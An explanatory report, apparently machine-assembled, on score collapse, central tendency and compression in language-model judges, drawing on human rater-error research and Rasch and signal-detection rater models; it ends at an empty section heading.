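# Score collapse and central tendency in language model evaluators

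## How a model judge gives a score, and what collapse looks like

Score collapse occurs when a language model used as a grader gives nearly every answer the same score, almost regardless of quality. Central tendency is a related and usually milder problem, also seen in human raters, of scoring near the middle of the scale and avoiding both ends. Both matter because developers now leave much of their grading to language models, which can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, while human raters are slow and expensive. Developers use the scores to help rank systems on benchmarks and choose which answers to train the next system on.

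A model judge is a language model used to evaluate text. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes the judge as receiving one or two texts with an instruction and returning a label from a small fixed set. The judge is often an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt, though some developers train models specifically for judging.

### The prompt and the rubric

Most grading prompts contain a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a template with a task description, the question and the answer to be graded, a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, and sometimes a sample answer worth full marks. Its instructions are to write feedback first and then give a whole-number score.

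Rubrics vary in how much of the scale they explain. The rubric in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) comes from a survey of workers who rated AI-written work in their own occupations, and it describes all nine points. A 1 means that the work needs redoing from scratch, a 7 that it is just good enough to use unedited, and a 9 that it is superior as it stands. The 0 to 100 prompt in *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) defines only 0 as unusable and 100 as flawless, leaving the judge to infer how a 71 differs from a 78.

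Both of these are pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one answer at a time on a numerical scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. Gondara and colleagues offered their judges five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; other prompts leave out the tie. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, they count the pair as a tie.

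Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments for large sets. Grading a hundred answers takes a hundred judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Pointwise scores also let an evaluator report what share of answers is good enough, which a ranking alone cannot show. However, the judge has to place each answer on the scale without seeing the others, and most of the harm from score collapse occurs in this setting.

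### From probabilities to a printed score

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word, or a digit) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. When the model is about to write the score, most of the probability normally falls on the digits permitted as scores, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found prompts where the most likely token was not a permitted score. The probabilities of the permitted scores, rescaled to add up to 1, form the judgment distribution for the answer being judged.

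Usually nobody looks at this distribution. The common setting, greedy decoding, prints the single most probable token, and the rest of the information is lost. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 and arrives at these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | .05 | .15 | .45 | .35 | 4.10 | 4 |
| Answer B | .05 | .15 | .20 | .40 | .20 | 3.55 | 4 |

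The mean weights each score by its probability. For A it is 2 × .05 + 3 × .15 + 4 × .45 + 5 × .35 = 4.10, and the same calculation for B gives 3.55. The judge's probabilities favour A, because a score of 1 or 2 is four times as likely for B (.20 against .05) and a 5 is much less likely. But 4 is the most probable digit in both rows, so the judge prints 4 for both answers and they tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the judge prints 5 for two short stories although their means are 3.84 and 3.31.

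Under greedy decoding, the probabilities can shift a lot without changing the printed score, which changes only when a different digit becomes the most probable, and then by at least a whole point. A run of identical 4s therefore has two possible explanations. The probabilities may barely differ from answer to answer, in which case the judge barely distinguishes the answers. Or the probabilities may differ, as they do for A and B, but greedy decoding hides the difference. In that case, using the probability-weighted mean instead of the most probable digit recovers some of it.

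*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft project that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade summaries and dialogue, reported two problems with using the printed score directly. On some tasks one digit dominated, "such as 3 for a 1 - 5 scale", which left little variation to correlate with human ratings. The models also usually printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many answers tied. To address both problems, *G-EVAL* used the probability-weighted mean computed above.

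### Six patterns that are easy to confuse

The phrase "bunched scores" can describe several different faults in a judge. The histograms below use invented data. Each square is one of twenty answers, and the first row shows the reference scores, which are the human or objective scores used to check the judge.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | ■■■ | ■■■■ | ■■■■■■ | ■■■■ | ■■■ |
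| Central tendency | | ■■■ | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | ■■■ | |
| Leniency with a ceiling | | ■■■ | ■■■■ | ■■■■■■ | ■■■■■■■ |
| Severity | ■■■■■■■ | ■■■■■■ | ■■■■ | ■■■ | |
| Compression | | | ■■■■■■■ | ■■■■■■■■■■ | ■■■ |
| Score collapse | | | ■ | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | ■ |

In the central tendency row, every score has moved one point towards 3, and both ends of the scale are empty. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of models as clinical raters, cites earlier reports of this pattern in model judges.

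The leniency row adds a point to every reference score except 5, which is already the top mark, so answers that deserved a 4 and answers that deserved a 5 now get the same score. This is a ceiling effect. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10, two Qwen3 judges gave scores clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale on the same solutions. A high average alone is weak evidence of leniency, because the answers may be good. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to the 500 difficult prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark from 0 to 5, its average was 97.4 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 100. Without reference scores, nobody can tell how much of that average the answers earned. But the average fell to 89.9 when only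 the scale changed, to one running from 0.74 to 1.48, which is a reason not to take the 97.4 literally.

Severity is the opposite of leniency, and it can leave the order of answers intact. Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 while the judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but with a pass mark of 7 the worker accepts three and the judge none. Something similar happened in their data, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored on average 3.23 points below the workers on the nine-point scale and passed 3.0% of the responses, compared with the workers' 61.1%.

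Compression is a narrower spread of scores than the differences in quality warrant, and it can occur anywhere on the scale. Central tendency is compression around the middle; in the compression row above, the scores cluster around 4 instead. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two judges told to use a five-point scale, one of which gives all five scores and the other only 3, 4 and 5. Compression can do harm even when the average is nearly right. The GPT-OSS-120B judge in Lyu and Thompson's audit scored only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average, yet it passed 78.4% of responses while they passed 61.1%, because its scores fell in a narrower range, bunched near the pass mark.

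Score collapse is the extreme case, and the scores often settle away from the midpoint, usually on a good but imperfect mark such as 4 out of 5 or 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues found leanings short of collapse in three models. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small favoured 4 on a five-point scale, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. Lyu and Thompson found full collapse in Llama-3.3-70B, which gave 8 out of 9 to nearly everything and so passed 97.9% of the responses. Anyone who checks only for scores clustered around the midpoint would miss all of these cases.

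A judge's average can be near the middle of the scale even when few of its scores are. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. Its average over 150 marks was 5.03, but almost all of the marks were either 3.5 or 7.5. The 15 marks that could be compared with the human examiners' marks were all one of these two values. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analysis, so the problem was in turning the analysis into a number.

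A finer scale brings a sixth pattern, the use of only a few of the many values on offer. Twenty invented answers on a scale from 0 to 100 might come out like this:

| 0–74 | 75 | 76–84 | 85 | 86–89 | 90 | 91–94 | 95 | 96–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | ■■■ | | ■■■■■■■■■ | | ■■■■■ | | ■■■ | |

Real judges have done much the same for years. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. The models rarely gave scores from 1 to 60 and gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92. Gondara and colleagues found the same pattern in three 2026 judges, which used between 33 and 37 of the 101 available scores, mostly multiples of five, across 15,406 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 70% of the answers one of four scores (85, 75, 45 or 65).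 The three 2026 judges did use low scores, so their scoring was coarse more than compressed.

### Simple measures, worked on eight answers

A handful of statistics can separate these patterns. Take eight answers with reference scores from 1 to 5 and two invented judges, one collapsed and one merely noisy:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
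| Collapsed judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Noisy judge | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The quickest check for collapse is the percentage of answers that receive the most common score. The collapsed judge gives a 4 to six of the eight answers, or 75%, while no value makes up more than 25% of the reference scores.

Entropy uses the whole histogram. If p is the share of answers that receive a given score, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 0 when every answer gets the same score and reaches its maximum, 2.32 bits on a five-point scale, when all five scores are equally common. The collapsed judge's shares are 1/8, 6/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.06 bits, compared with 2.25 for the reference. Raising 2 to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common scores, which is about 2.1 for this judge and 4.8 for the reference. Gondara and colleagues found that, by the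 same conversion, their three judges' scores from 0 to 100 were equivalent to only 9 to 12 equally common values.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the reference scores. Here it is 0.50 / 1.22 = 0.41. For the GPT-OSS-120B judge above, Lyu and Thompson report 0.83.

The compression slope is the change in the judge's score per one-point change in the reference score, based on a straight line fitted to the data. For each answer, the reference score's difference from its mean is multiplied by the judge score's difference from its mean. The slope is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared reference differences. For the collapsed judge, only answers 1 and 8 have nonzero products, because every other judge score equals the mean of 4. The slope is (2 + 2) / 12 = 0.33, so the judge's score rises by about a third of a point for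 each one-point rise in the reference score.

The last measure is the tie rate, the share of answer pairs in which the judge gives both answers the same score. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the six answers that scored 4 tie with one another in 15 of them, or 54%.

| | Reference | Collapsed judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of most used score | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.25 | 1.06 | 2.25 |
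| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Compression slope | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tie rate | 11% | 54% | 11% |
| Mean minus reference mean | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |

The noisy judge shows that a slope can be low without compression. Its scores are spread exactly as widely as the reference scores, but its slope is only 0.67. The slope equals the spread ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores, so anything that lowers the correlation also lowers the slope. Errors in the reference scores have this effect, and they also cause regression to the mean, in which answers picked for an extreme noisy score tend to look less extreme when measured again. A low slope suggests compression if the spread ratio is also low, and disagreement or noise if the ratio is near 1.

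Ranking accuracy would not have distinguished these two judges. The reference scores differ in 25 of the 28 pairs. With one point for the right order and half a point for a tie, the collapsed judge gets 0.76 and the noisy judge 0.78. The collapsed judge never reverses a pair but ties 12 of the 25, whereas the noisy judge ties three and reverses four. Lyu and Thompson therefore also report pair coverage, the share of pairs with different reference scores that the judge orders rather than ties. Llama-3.3-70B ordered only 5.1% of them. It was right on 63% of those it ordered, which is respectable compared with the other judges, but its accuracy falls to 0.507, barely better than chance, when ties are counted.

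## What research on human raters found

Psychologists described most of these patterns in people long before language models were used as evaluators. Central tendency is among the oldest. The American psychologist Harry Hollingworth named it in 1909, after experiments in which people tried to reproduce arm movements of different lengths. They made the long movements too short and the short ones too long. They had no consistent error at a length in between, and this neutral point moved whenever Hollingworth changed the range of lengths.

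### Judgments pulled towards the middle of a series

Habits of arm movement might have explained part of that result, so in 1910 Hollingworth tested judgments of squares instead. Ten students at Barnard College in New York each looked at a grey cardboard square for five seconds, rested their eyes on a dark screen for another five, and then picked the matching size from 30 squares on a wall. Each series had five sizes. Once the students had judged every size three times, Hollingworth dropped the smallest and added a larger one, so each added square started as the largest in the series and became the smallest before it was dropped.

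The students overestimated most squares, but the amount depended on the other sizes in the series. When the square 11 cm wide was the largest of the five, their matches were on average 3.1 mm too wide. Over the next four series, as it went from second largest to smallest, the error was 2.1, 4.2, 7.5 and 13.1 mm. Five other squares passed through all five positions, and their errors shifted the same way, with a few exceptions.

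Hollingworth proposed that people adapt to the median of a series, come to expect it, and shift their judgments of the other sizes towards it. The 1909 experiments fit this account. People made no large consistent error when they judged a length that was not part of a series, and the effect faded as the gap between judgments grew.

The psychologist Donald Johnson proposed in 1952 that central tendency is simply regression to the mean. Whenever judgments correlate imperfectly with the things judged, the average judgment of an extreme item lies closer to the middle than the item does. If he was right, making items harder to tell apart should increase the regression. Mullally tested this in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency* (1967) by having 52 students rate slides of blue and green dots from 0 to 10 for how much of one colour they contained. As predicted, students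 who saw each slide for a twenty-fifth of a second showed more regression than those who saw it for a second.

Mullally thought that most of this might be an artefact of how the slides and the scale were constructed, rather than a result of poor perception. On a scale with ends, raters can only misjudge the bluest slide by rating it too low. A related 1963 experiment by Johnson and King found that the pull towards the middle was weaker at an end of the scale that people could tie to an unmistakable example, a slide of one pure colour.

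So there are two candidate causes, expectation and noise, and later Bayesian accounts combine them. Neither requires a timid or careless rater.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Industrial psychologists used the same name for a slightly different problem, in which supervisors' ratings clustered around the middle of a printed scale regardless of where the middle of the group was. J. P. Guilford's textbook *Psychometric Methods* (1954) attributed this "error of central tendency" largely to raters' hesitation to give extreme ratings to people whose work they do not know well. Finley (1975), in a review of rating methods, added that unmotivated raters can call everybody average to finish quickly and make few large mistakes, and that cautious raters can do the same to avoid taking a risk.

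Raters who can tell good work from bad might still choose to be lenient. Supervisors who give their staff low ratings may reflect badly on themselves, and may have to defend the ratings face to face. In a 1951 study that Finley cites, ratings were higher when they counted towards recruitment and placement than when researchers collected them only for research.

Training has not worked well as a remedy for central tendency. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, cite three training studies that came after Finley's work and describe the tendency as highly resistant to change. Finley had considered careful training the most promising remedy for the tendency, which seemed especially common among inexperienced raters.

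### Different definitions, different verdicts

This was difficult partly because researchers did not agree on what they were trying to remove. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found four ways of measuring central tendency or the related problem of restriction of range. Most researchers computed the standard deviation of the ratings. Some looked at how sharply peaked the histogram was, or checked whether an analysis of variance found any reliable difference between the people rated. Others compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale.

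Only the comparison with the midpoint concerns the middle of the scale. The other three would flag a rater who gives everyone top marks just as readily as one who gives everyone a 3. Saal and colleagues therefore recommended using "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster around the midpoint, and "restriction of range" for ratings that cluster anywhere on the scale. "Restriction of range" covers what this report calls compression.

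The midpoint test can also wrongly indicate central tendency, because a rater who gives half 1s and half 5s averages exactly 3. The Claude Haiku 4.5 exam marks described earlier, which formed two clusters on either side of the middle, would look like central tendency on this test alone.

A study's outcome can depend on which definition it uses. The same three researchers had police sergeants rate their subordinates in two formats. On a graphic scale, the sergeants marked a position along a line. On a mixed standard scale, they read descriptions of good, average and poor performance in jumbled order and said whether the officer was better than, equal to or worse than each. The researchers then compared the quality of the ratings from the two formats, using every definition they had found in the literature. The table shows how many definitions favoured each format.

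| What the definitions were meant to measure | Graphic scale better | Mixed standard scale better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo (one overall impression colours every rating) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leniency or severity | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Central tendency or restricted range | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement between raters | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Results for central tendency were fairly consistent here, and the contradictions were mostly about halo, leniency and agreement. One contradiction comes from the definitions, because researchers used the distance between the average rating and the midpoint to measure both leniency, where closer is better, and central tendency, where closer is worse. On that statistic, the mixed standard scale did better on leniency and the graphic scale did better on central tendency. Saal and colleagues also objected to treating an average above the midpoint as a sign of leniency,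 because employers select and train their staff so that most of them will be better than average.

### Fewer "errors" can mean less accuracy

These definitions all describe the distribution of ratings without comparing the ratings with the performance being rated. In a workplace, there is usually no independent measure of performance to compare them with. Laboratory researchers therefore write or film performances whose quality they know in advance, or use the average of expert ratings as the target.

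Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, used this approach to test the standard training of the day, which taught raters to recognize and avoid halo and leniency. Students who received the training showed less of both than untrained students, but their ratings were also less accurate. They had apparently replaced one habit with another by learning to produce ratings that looked respectable.

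One exception was a 1975 experiment by Walter Borman, cited by Saal and colleagues, in which training against halo seemed to make raters' profiles of people more accurate, even though the raters agreed with one another less. But the broader evidence does not support using error measures as a stand-in for accuracy. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, pooled correlations between error measures and accuracy from earlier studies and found an average close to zero.

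The eight-answer example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The collapsed judge misses the reference scores by 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points, an average of 1. The noisy judge misses each by 1 point, so its average is also 1. A check on the spread of scores flags only the collapsed judge, although both are equally far from the reference on average. Telling the collapsed judge to use more of the scale would spread out its scores but might not make them more accurate.

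The near-zero average correlation means that, across the pooled studies, the shape of the ratings is a poor guide to their accuracy. Restricted range can still be harmful. If a rater gives every candidate a 4, the ratings are useless for choosing between them, even if a 4 is close to the right score for most.

### What compressed ratings do in companies

Field studies support this and, to some extent, Guilford's explanation. In *Discretion and Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Frank Moers (2005) analysed a company's performance ratings. Managers gave more compressed and more lenient ratings when they used subjective measures of performance or had to combine several objective ones. Both give managers more discretion, and compressed ratings make it harder to decide whom to promote.

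Jasmijn Bol's *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (2011) examined ratings at a financial services company and how employees performed afterwards. Ratings were more compressed and more lenient where information about an employee was harder to gather, roughly as Guilford had proposed, and where manager and employee had a strong relationship. Compressed ratings were associated with less improvement in later performance. Lenient ratings were not, and if anything the employees who received them did better afterwards. These are correlations, so other differences between managers could explain them, but they suggest that failing to distinguish between employees does more harm than rating them generously on average.

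Some companies respond with a forced distribution, which requires managers to put a fixed percentage of staff in each category, for example 10% at the top, 80% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. The fixed percentages rule out leniency and central tendency. Finley notes that the task is also fairly easy, because managers do not have to distinguish between people who are about equally good.

The trouble is that the quotas come from somewhere other than the people being rated. Suppose two teams of five have the following true quality on a five-point scale, and each manager must name one high performer, three middling ones and one low performer:

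| | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Team B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A worker whose true quality is 3 gets the lowest grade in team A and the highest in team B. Finley makes the same objection more generally, arguing that forced distributions usually assume a normal curve, which seldom suits a workforce already shaped by hiring, dismissal and promotion. Quotas also don't guarantee that the right people end up in each category, because a manager can put favourites at the top of a forced distribution as easily as under any other system.

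One old remedy for the problem of unequal teams was to have every manager also rate a few key employees whom all the managers knew. The ratings of these employees then served as reference points for putting the teams' ratings on a common scale.

Whether forced distributions raise performance depends on whether the people being rated can sabotage one another. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, paid participants in a laboratory to do a tedious task, with bonuses that depended on a supervisor's ratings. Output was about 6% to 12% higher when supervisors had to give different grades. When they added a simple way for workers to sabotage each other, forced distributions became harmful.

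### A model of severity

Forced distributions change the ratings without asking how they came about. Educational testing took another route, which was to estimate each rater's habits from the data and allow for them when estimating quality. The most widely used model for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre published in 1989. It builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, write it like this:

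log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − β_i − α_j − τ_k

- P_nijk is the probability that rater j gives person n a score of k on item i, and P_nij(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it.
- θ_n (theta) is the quality of the person's work.
- β_i (beta) is the difficulty of the item, such as one criterion in an essay rubric. A higher β means that good scores are harder to get on it.
- α_j (alpha) is the severity of the rater.
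- τ_k (tau) is the threshold between score k−1 and score k. In this version it is the same for every rater.

The left-hand side is the log odds of the higher of two adjacent scores. At 0, both scores are equally likely. At 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower, and at −1 the reverse is true. Suppose an essay has quality 1.5, the item has difficulty 0, the rater has severity 0.5 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. The log odds are 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a rater who gives one of these two scores will give the 4 about 62% of the time. If the rater is one unit more severe, the log odds drop to −0.5 and the chance of a 4 falls to 38%.

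Once the raters' severities are known, an essay's score can be adjusted for a harsh rater. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which accompanies the software that fits the model, describes each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". Raters may differ, as long as they differ consistently.

Estimating this requires some overlap between raters, just as managers needed shared employees. If two raters never mark the same work, and no chain of other raters connects them, nobody can tell a harsh rater from a weak batch of essays. One of the data sets that Eckes and Jin analysed came from a test of German for international students, in which 18 raters marked 307 essays, with two raters for each essay. To connect all the raters, one of them also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles.

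### Two equally severe raters

Severity (α) is a constant in the equation, so raising it lowers the expected score of every essay. A rater with central tendency scores good essays too low and bad essays too high. No single value of α can produce both effects, so the version with shared thresholds cannot represent central tendency. The same limitation applies to two studies of language model judges that used this version. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to 17 judges, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) fitted it to 12.

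A simple fix is to give each rater their own thresholds, replacing τ_k with τ_jk. For example, two raters might both have severity 0 and rate an item of difficulty 0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rater A's four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Rater B's are twice as far apart, at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

If both raters score a strong essay, with quality 2, rater A's log odds at the four steps up the scale are 2 − (−1.5) = 3.5, then 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. All four are positive, so each score is more likely than the one below it, and a 5 is the most likely. Rater B's log odds are 5, 3, 1 and −1. The last is negative, so a 4 is more likely than a 5.

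The probability of each score is calculated from a running total of the steps up to that score. For scores 1 to 5, the totals are 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 for rater A, and 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8 for rater B. Taking the exponential of each total and dividing it by the sum of that rater's five exponentials gives the probabilities. A language model turns its numbers for each token into probabilities in the same way. Rater A gives the strong essay a 5 with probability .57, and rater B does so with probability .21.

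The table adds an average essay (quality 0), a weak one (quality −2) and a third rater. Rater C has the same thresholds as A but half the discrimination. Discrimination multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation and describes how sharply a rater responds to differences in quality.

| | Rater A | Rater B (wide thresholds) | Rater C (low discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, weak essay | 1.52 | 2.02 | 1.84 |
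| Expected score, average essay | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Expected score, strong essay | 4.48 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Chance that the average essay gets a 1 or a 5 | 11% | 2% | 22% |

Rater B scores the weak essay half a point higher than rater A and the strong essay half a point lower, although the two raters are equally severe. A difference in severity cannot produce this pattern. Giving rater A a severity of 0.85 would lower the strong essay's score to 3.98, matching rater B's, but it would also lower the weak essay's score from 1.52 to 1.24, further from rater B's 2.02.

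Rater C's expected scores are also drawn towards the middle, because C's scores depend more on chance and less on quality. Unlike rater B, who avoids the ends of the scale, C gives the average essay a 1 or a 5 twice as often as rater A does. But C gives the strong essay a 5 less often, about 44% of the time against A's 57%. This pull towards the middle is another form of Johnson's regression effect, and it gives C, like the noisy judge in the previous section, a low compression slope without a narrow spread of scores.

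Rater-specific thresholds can also describe scores that cluster away from the middle of the scale. A rater with thresholds of −4, −4, −4 and 4 moves up to a 4 very easily but rarely goes beyond it. This rater would give a 4 to the weak essay 86% of the time, the average essay 96% of the time and the strong essay 88% of the time. This is score collapse onto a 4 out of 5, similar to that of some model judges in the previous section.

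Giving every rater separate thresholds adds many parameters to the model. In 2018, Jin and Wang proposed a version with fewer parameters that multiplies the shared thresholds by a single number for each rater, ω_j (omega). A rater with ω above 1 has widely spaced thresholds and favours the middle of the scale, while one with ω below 1 favours the ends. Rater B has an ω of 2 relative to rater A.

Real raters differ less than that. Eckes and Jin found ω values from 0.69 to 1.44 among the 18 raters of German essays. Raters 4 and 18 are similar to the invented pair above. They had nearly the same severity, and their average scores were 3.72 and 3.81 on a scale from 2 to 5. Their ω values were 1.27 and 0.82, and the standard deviations of their scores were 0.76 and 1.01. The effect on the people being tested was modest. In another study by the same two researchers, allowing for ω moved the average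 examinee by about five places in the ranking for writing and three for speaking.

A rater can be "central" in this model's sense without scoring near the midpoint. Rater 1 had the highest ω in the group but an average score of 4.52 out of 5. The estimates are also relative to the rest of the panel, because Eckes and Jin had no expert rater to serve as a standard and so fixed the average ω at 1. If all 18 raters had avoided the ends of the scale equally, all of them would have appeared normal.

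### Finding central raters in the data

Before there were models with a centrality parameter, researchers fitted the severity model and then searched the residuals for signs of central tendency. The standard guide is Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, published in two parts in 2003 and 2004. Researchers still use three indices from this line of work, along with the plain standard deviation of a rater's scores.

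The oldest measure, infit, shows how far a rater's scores stray from the model's predictions. It averages the squared residuals (actual score minus predicted score) after scaling them so that a rater whose scores vary as much as predicted gets a value of 1. Researchers expected a central rater's scores to be too predictable, giving an infit well below 1, and often used 0.75 as the cutoff.

Another index is the correlation between a rater's residuals and the expected scores. A central rater might give a 4 when the expected score is 4.5 and a 2 when it is 1.5. The residuals are then negative for good work and positive for bad work, which makes the correlation negative. A value below about −.30 may indicate central tendency. The third index is the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which are fitted separately for each rater. A large value means the thresholds are widely spaced, as with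 rater B.

Jin and Eckes tested all four measures on simulated raters whose true ω they knew. The simulations used 25 raters, a five-point scale and up to 1,000 examinees. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the true values. The four scoring criteria were similar in difficulty in the first column and 2, 3 and 4 units apart in the others.

| | Similar difficulty | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
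|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | −.89 | −.71 | −.04 | .60 |
| Residual–expected correlation | −.95 | −.98 | −.98 | −.98 |
| Standard deviation of thresholds | .98 | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Standard deviation of scores | −.90 | −.93 | −.95 | −.96 |

Low infit identifies central raters when the criteria are about equally difficult. As the difficulties spread out, infit stops identifying them, and eventually central raters have high infit instead. Myford and Wolfe had anticipated this with a hypothetical rater who gives one person the same middling mark on ten traits, some very easy and some very hard. The model predicts high marks on the easy traits and low marks on the hard ones, so the rater's flat scores consistently differ from the predictions, which raises infit. Yue's (2011) dissertation also found that fit statistics were poor at separating central raters from normal ones.

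The bottom row is the most relevant for anyone without the software. The standard deviation of the raw scores, which takes seconds to compute, did nearly as well as the indices that need a fitted model. The simulation favored this measure, however, because every rater received examinees from the same population. In practice, a rater's scores may have a narrow spread simply because the work was all similar, and the raw standard deviation doesn't separate this from central tendency. Comparing raters on the same work removes that problem.

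Raters also seem to keep this kind of habit when they change scales. Jin and Eckes studied 31 people who rated spoken German on a four-point scale for some tasks and a three-point scale for others. The standard deviations of their scores on the two scales correlated at .76, while the raters' infit values correlated at .09.

### Poor perception or cautious scoring

The Rasch family describes the scores a rater gives and says little about what goes on before them. Models based on signal detection theory, which began as a way of describing how people pick out faint signals from noise, split the process into two steps. Lawrence DeCarlo (2005), in *A Model of Rater Behavior in Essay Grading Based on Signal Detection Theory*, supposes that an essay belongs to one of several true quality levels and that the rater forms a noisy impression of it. The rater then compares this impression with a set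 of personal cut-offs, known as criteria, to decide on a score. For rater j and an essay at level η (eta),

P(score ≤ k) = F(c_jk − d_j η)

Here c_jk is the rater's cut-off between score k and the next one up, and d_j is the distance between the rater's impressions of neighbouring quality levels. A large d_j means the rater can tell the levels apart clearly. F is a function that rises from 0 to 1, often the logistic curve.

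Suppose there are five quality levels, numbered 0 to 4, and a rater with d = 3. The average impressions are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and sensible cut-offs lie halfway between them, at 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5. The rater then gives a top-level essay a 5 about 82% of the time. If only the two outer cut-offs move, to −1.5 and 13.5, the rater can still tell the quality levels apart as well as before, but gives a top-level essay a 5 only 18% of the time and a bottom-level essay a 1 equally rarely.

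Such a rater perceives more of the differences in quality than the scores show. A rater with a small d and well-placed cut-offs perceives those differences poorly, so moving the cut-offs would not help. The two explanations given earlier for a model judge's run of identical 4s differ in much the same way.

The most general of the recent rater models allows for both faults at once. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, start from the same log odds as before but give them a slope. In the notation used above:

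log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = φ_ij (θ_n − δ_nijk)

The slope φ_ij (phi) is the discrimination of rater j on item i. The model builds it from one part that belongs to the item and another that belongs to the rater, so an undiscriminating rater shows up as such, as rater C would. Everything that makes a score harder to reach goes into δ_nijk (delta), which is a sum of five terms:

- the rater's severity on that particular item;
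- the rater's bias for or against that particular person;
- the rater's own threshold for score k;
- the item's own threshold for score k;
- whatever makes the item unusually hard or easy for that person.

Rater B's wide thresholds belong in the third term. The second term accounts for the fact that a rater can be harsh with some people and generous with others but look average overall, which the older models left out.

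Mignemi and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that quality follows a normal curve. Their model estimates the shape of the distribution from the ratings, and that shape can be lopsided or have several peaks. This is nearly the reverse of a forced distribution, which sets the shape first and makes the ratings fit it.

An extended version accounts for the order in which a rater works. It lets discrimination rise or fall as the rater learns or gets tired, and it lets each score depend partly on the quality of the person rated just before. Similarly, Hollingworth's students judged a square differently depending on the others they had been shown.

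A model this flexible needs a lot of ratings. With many raters, it can estimate how raters vary in general and use that to make the estimate for each one more stable. For panels of about five raters, which are common in schools and clinics, Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating this general variation and recommend treating each rater separately.

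## Theories of why judges avoid the ends of the scale

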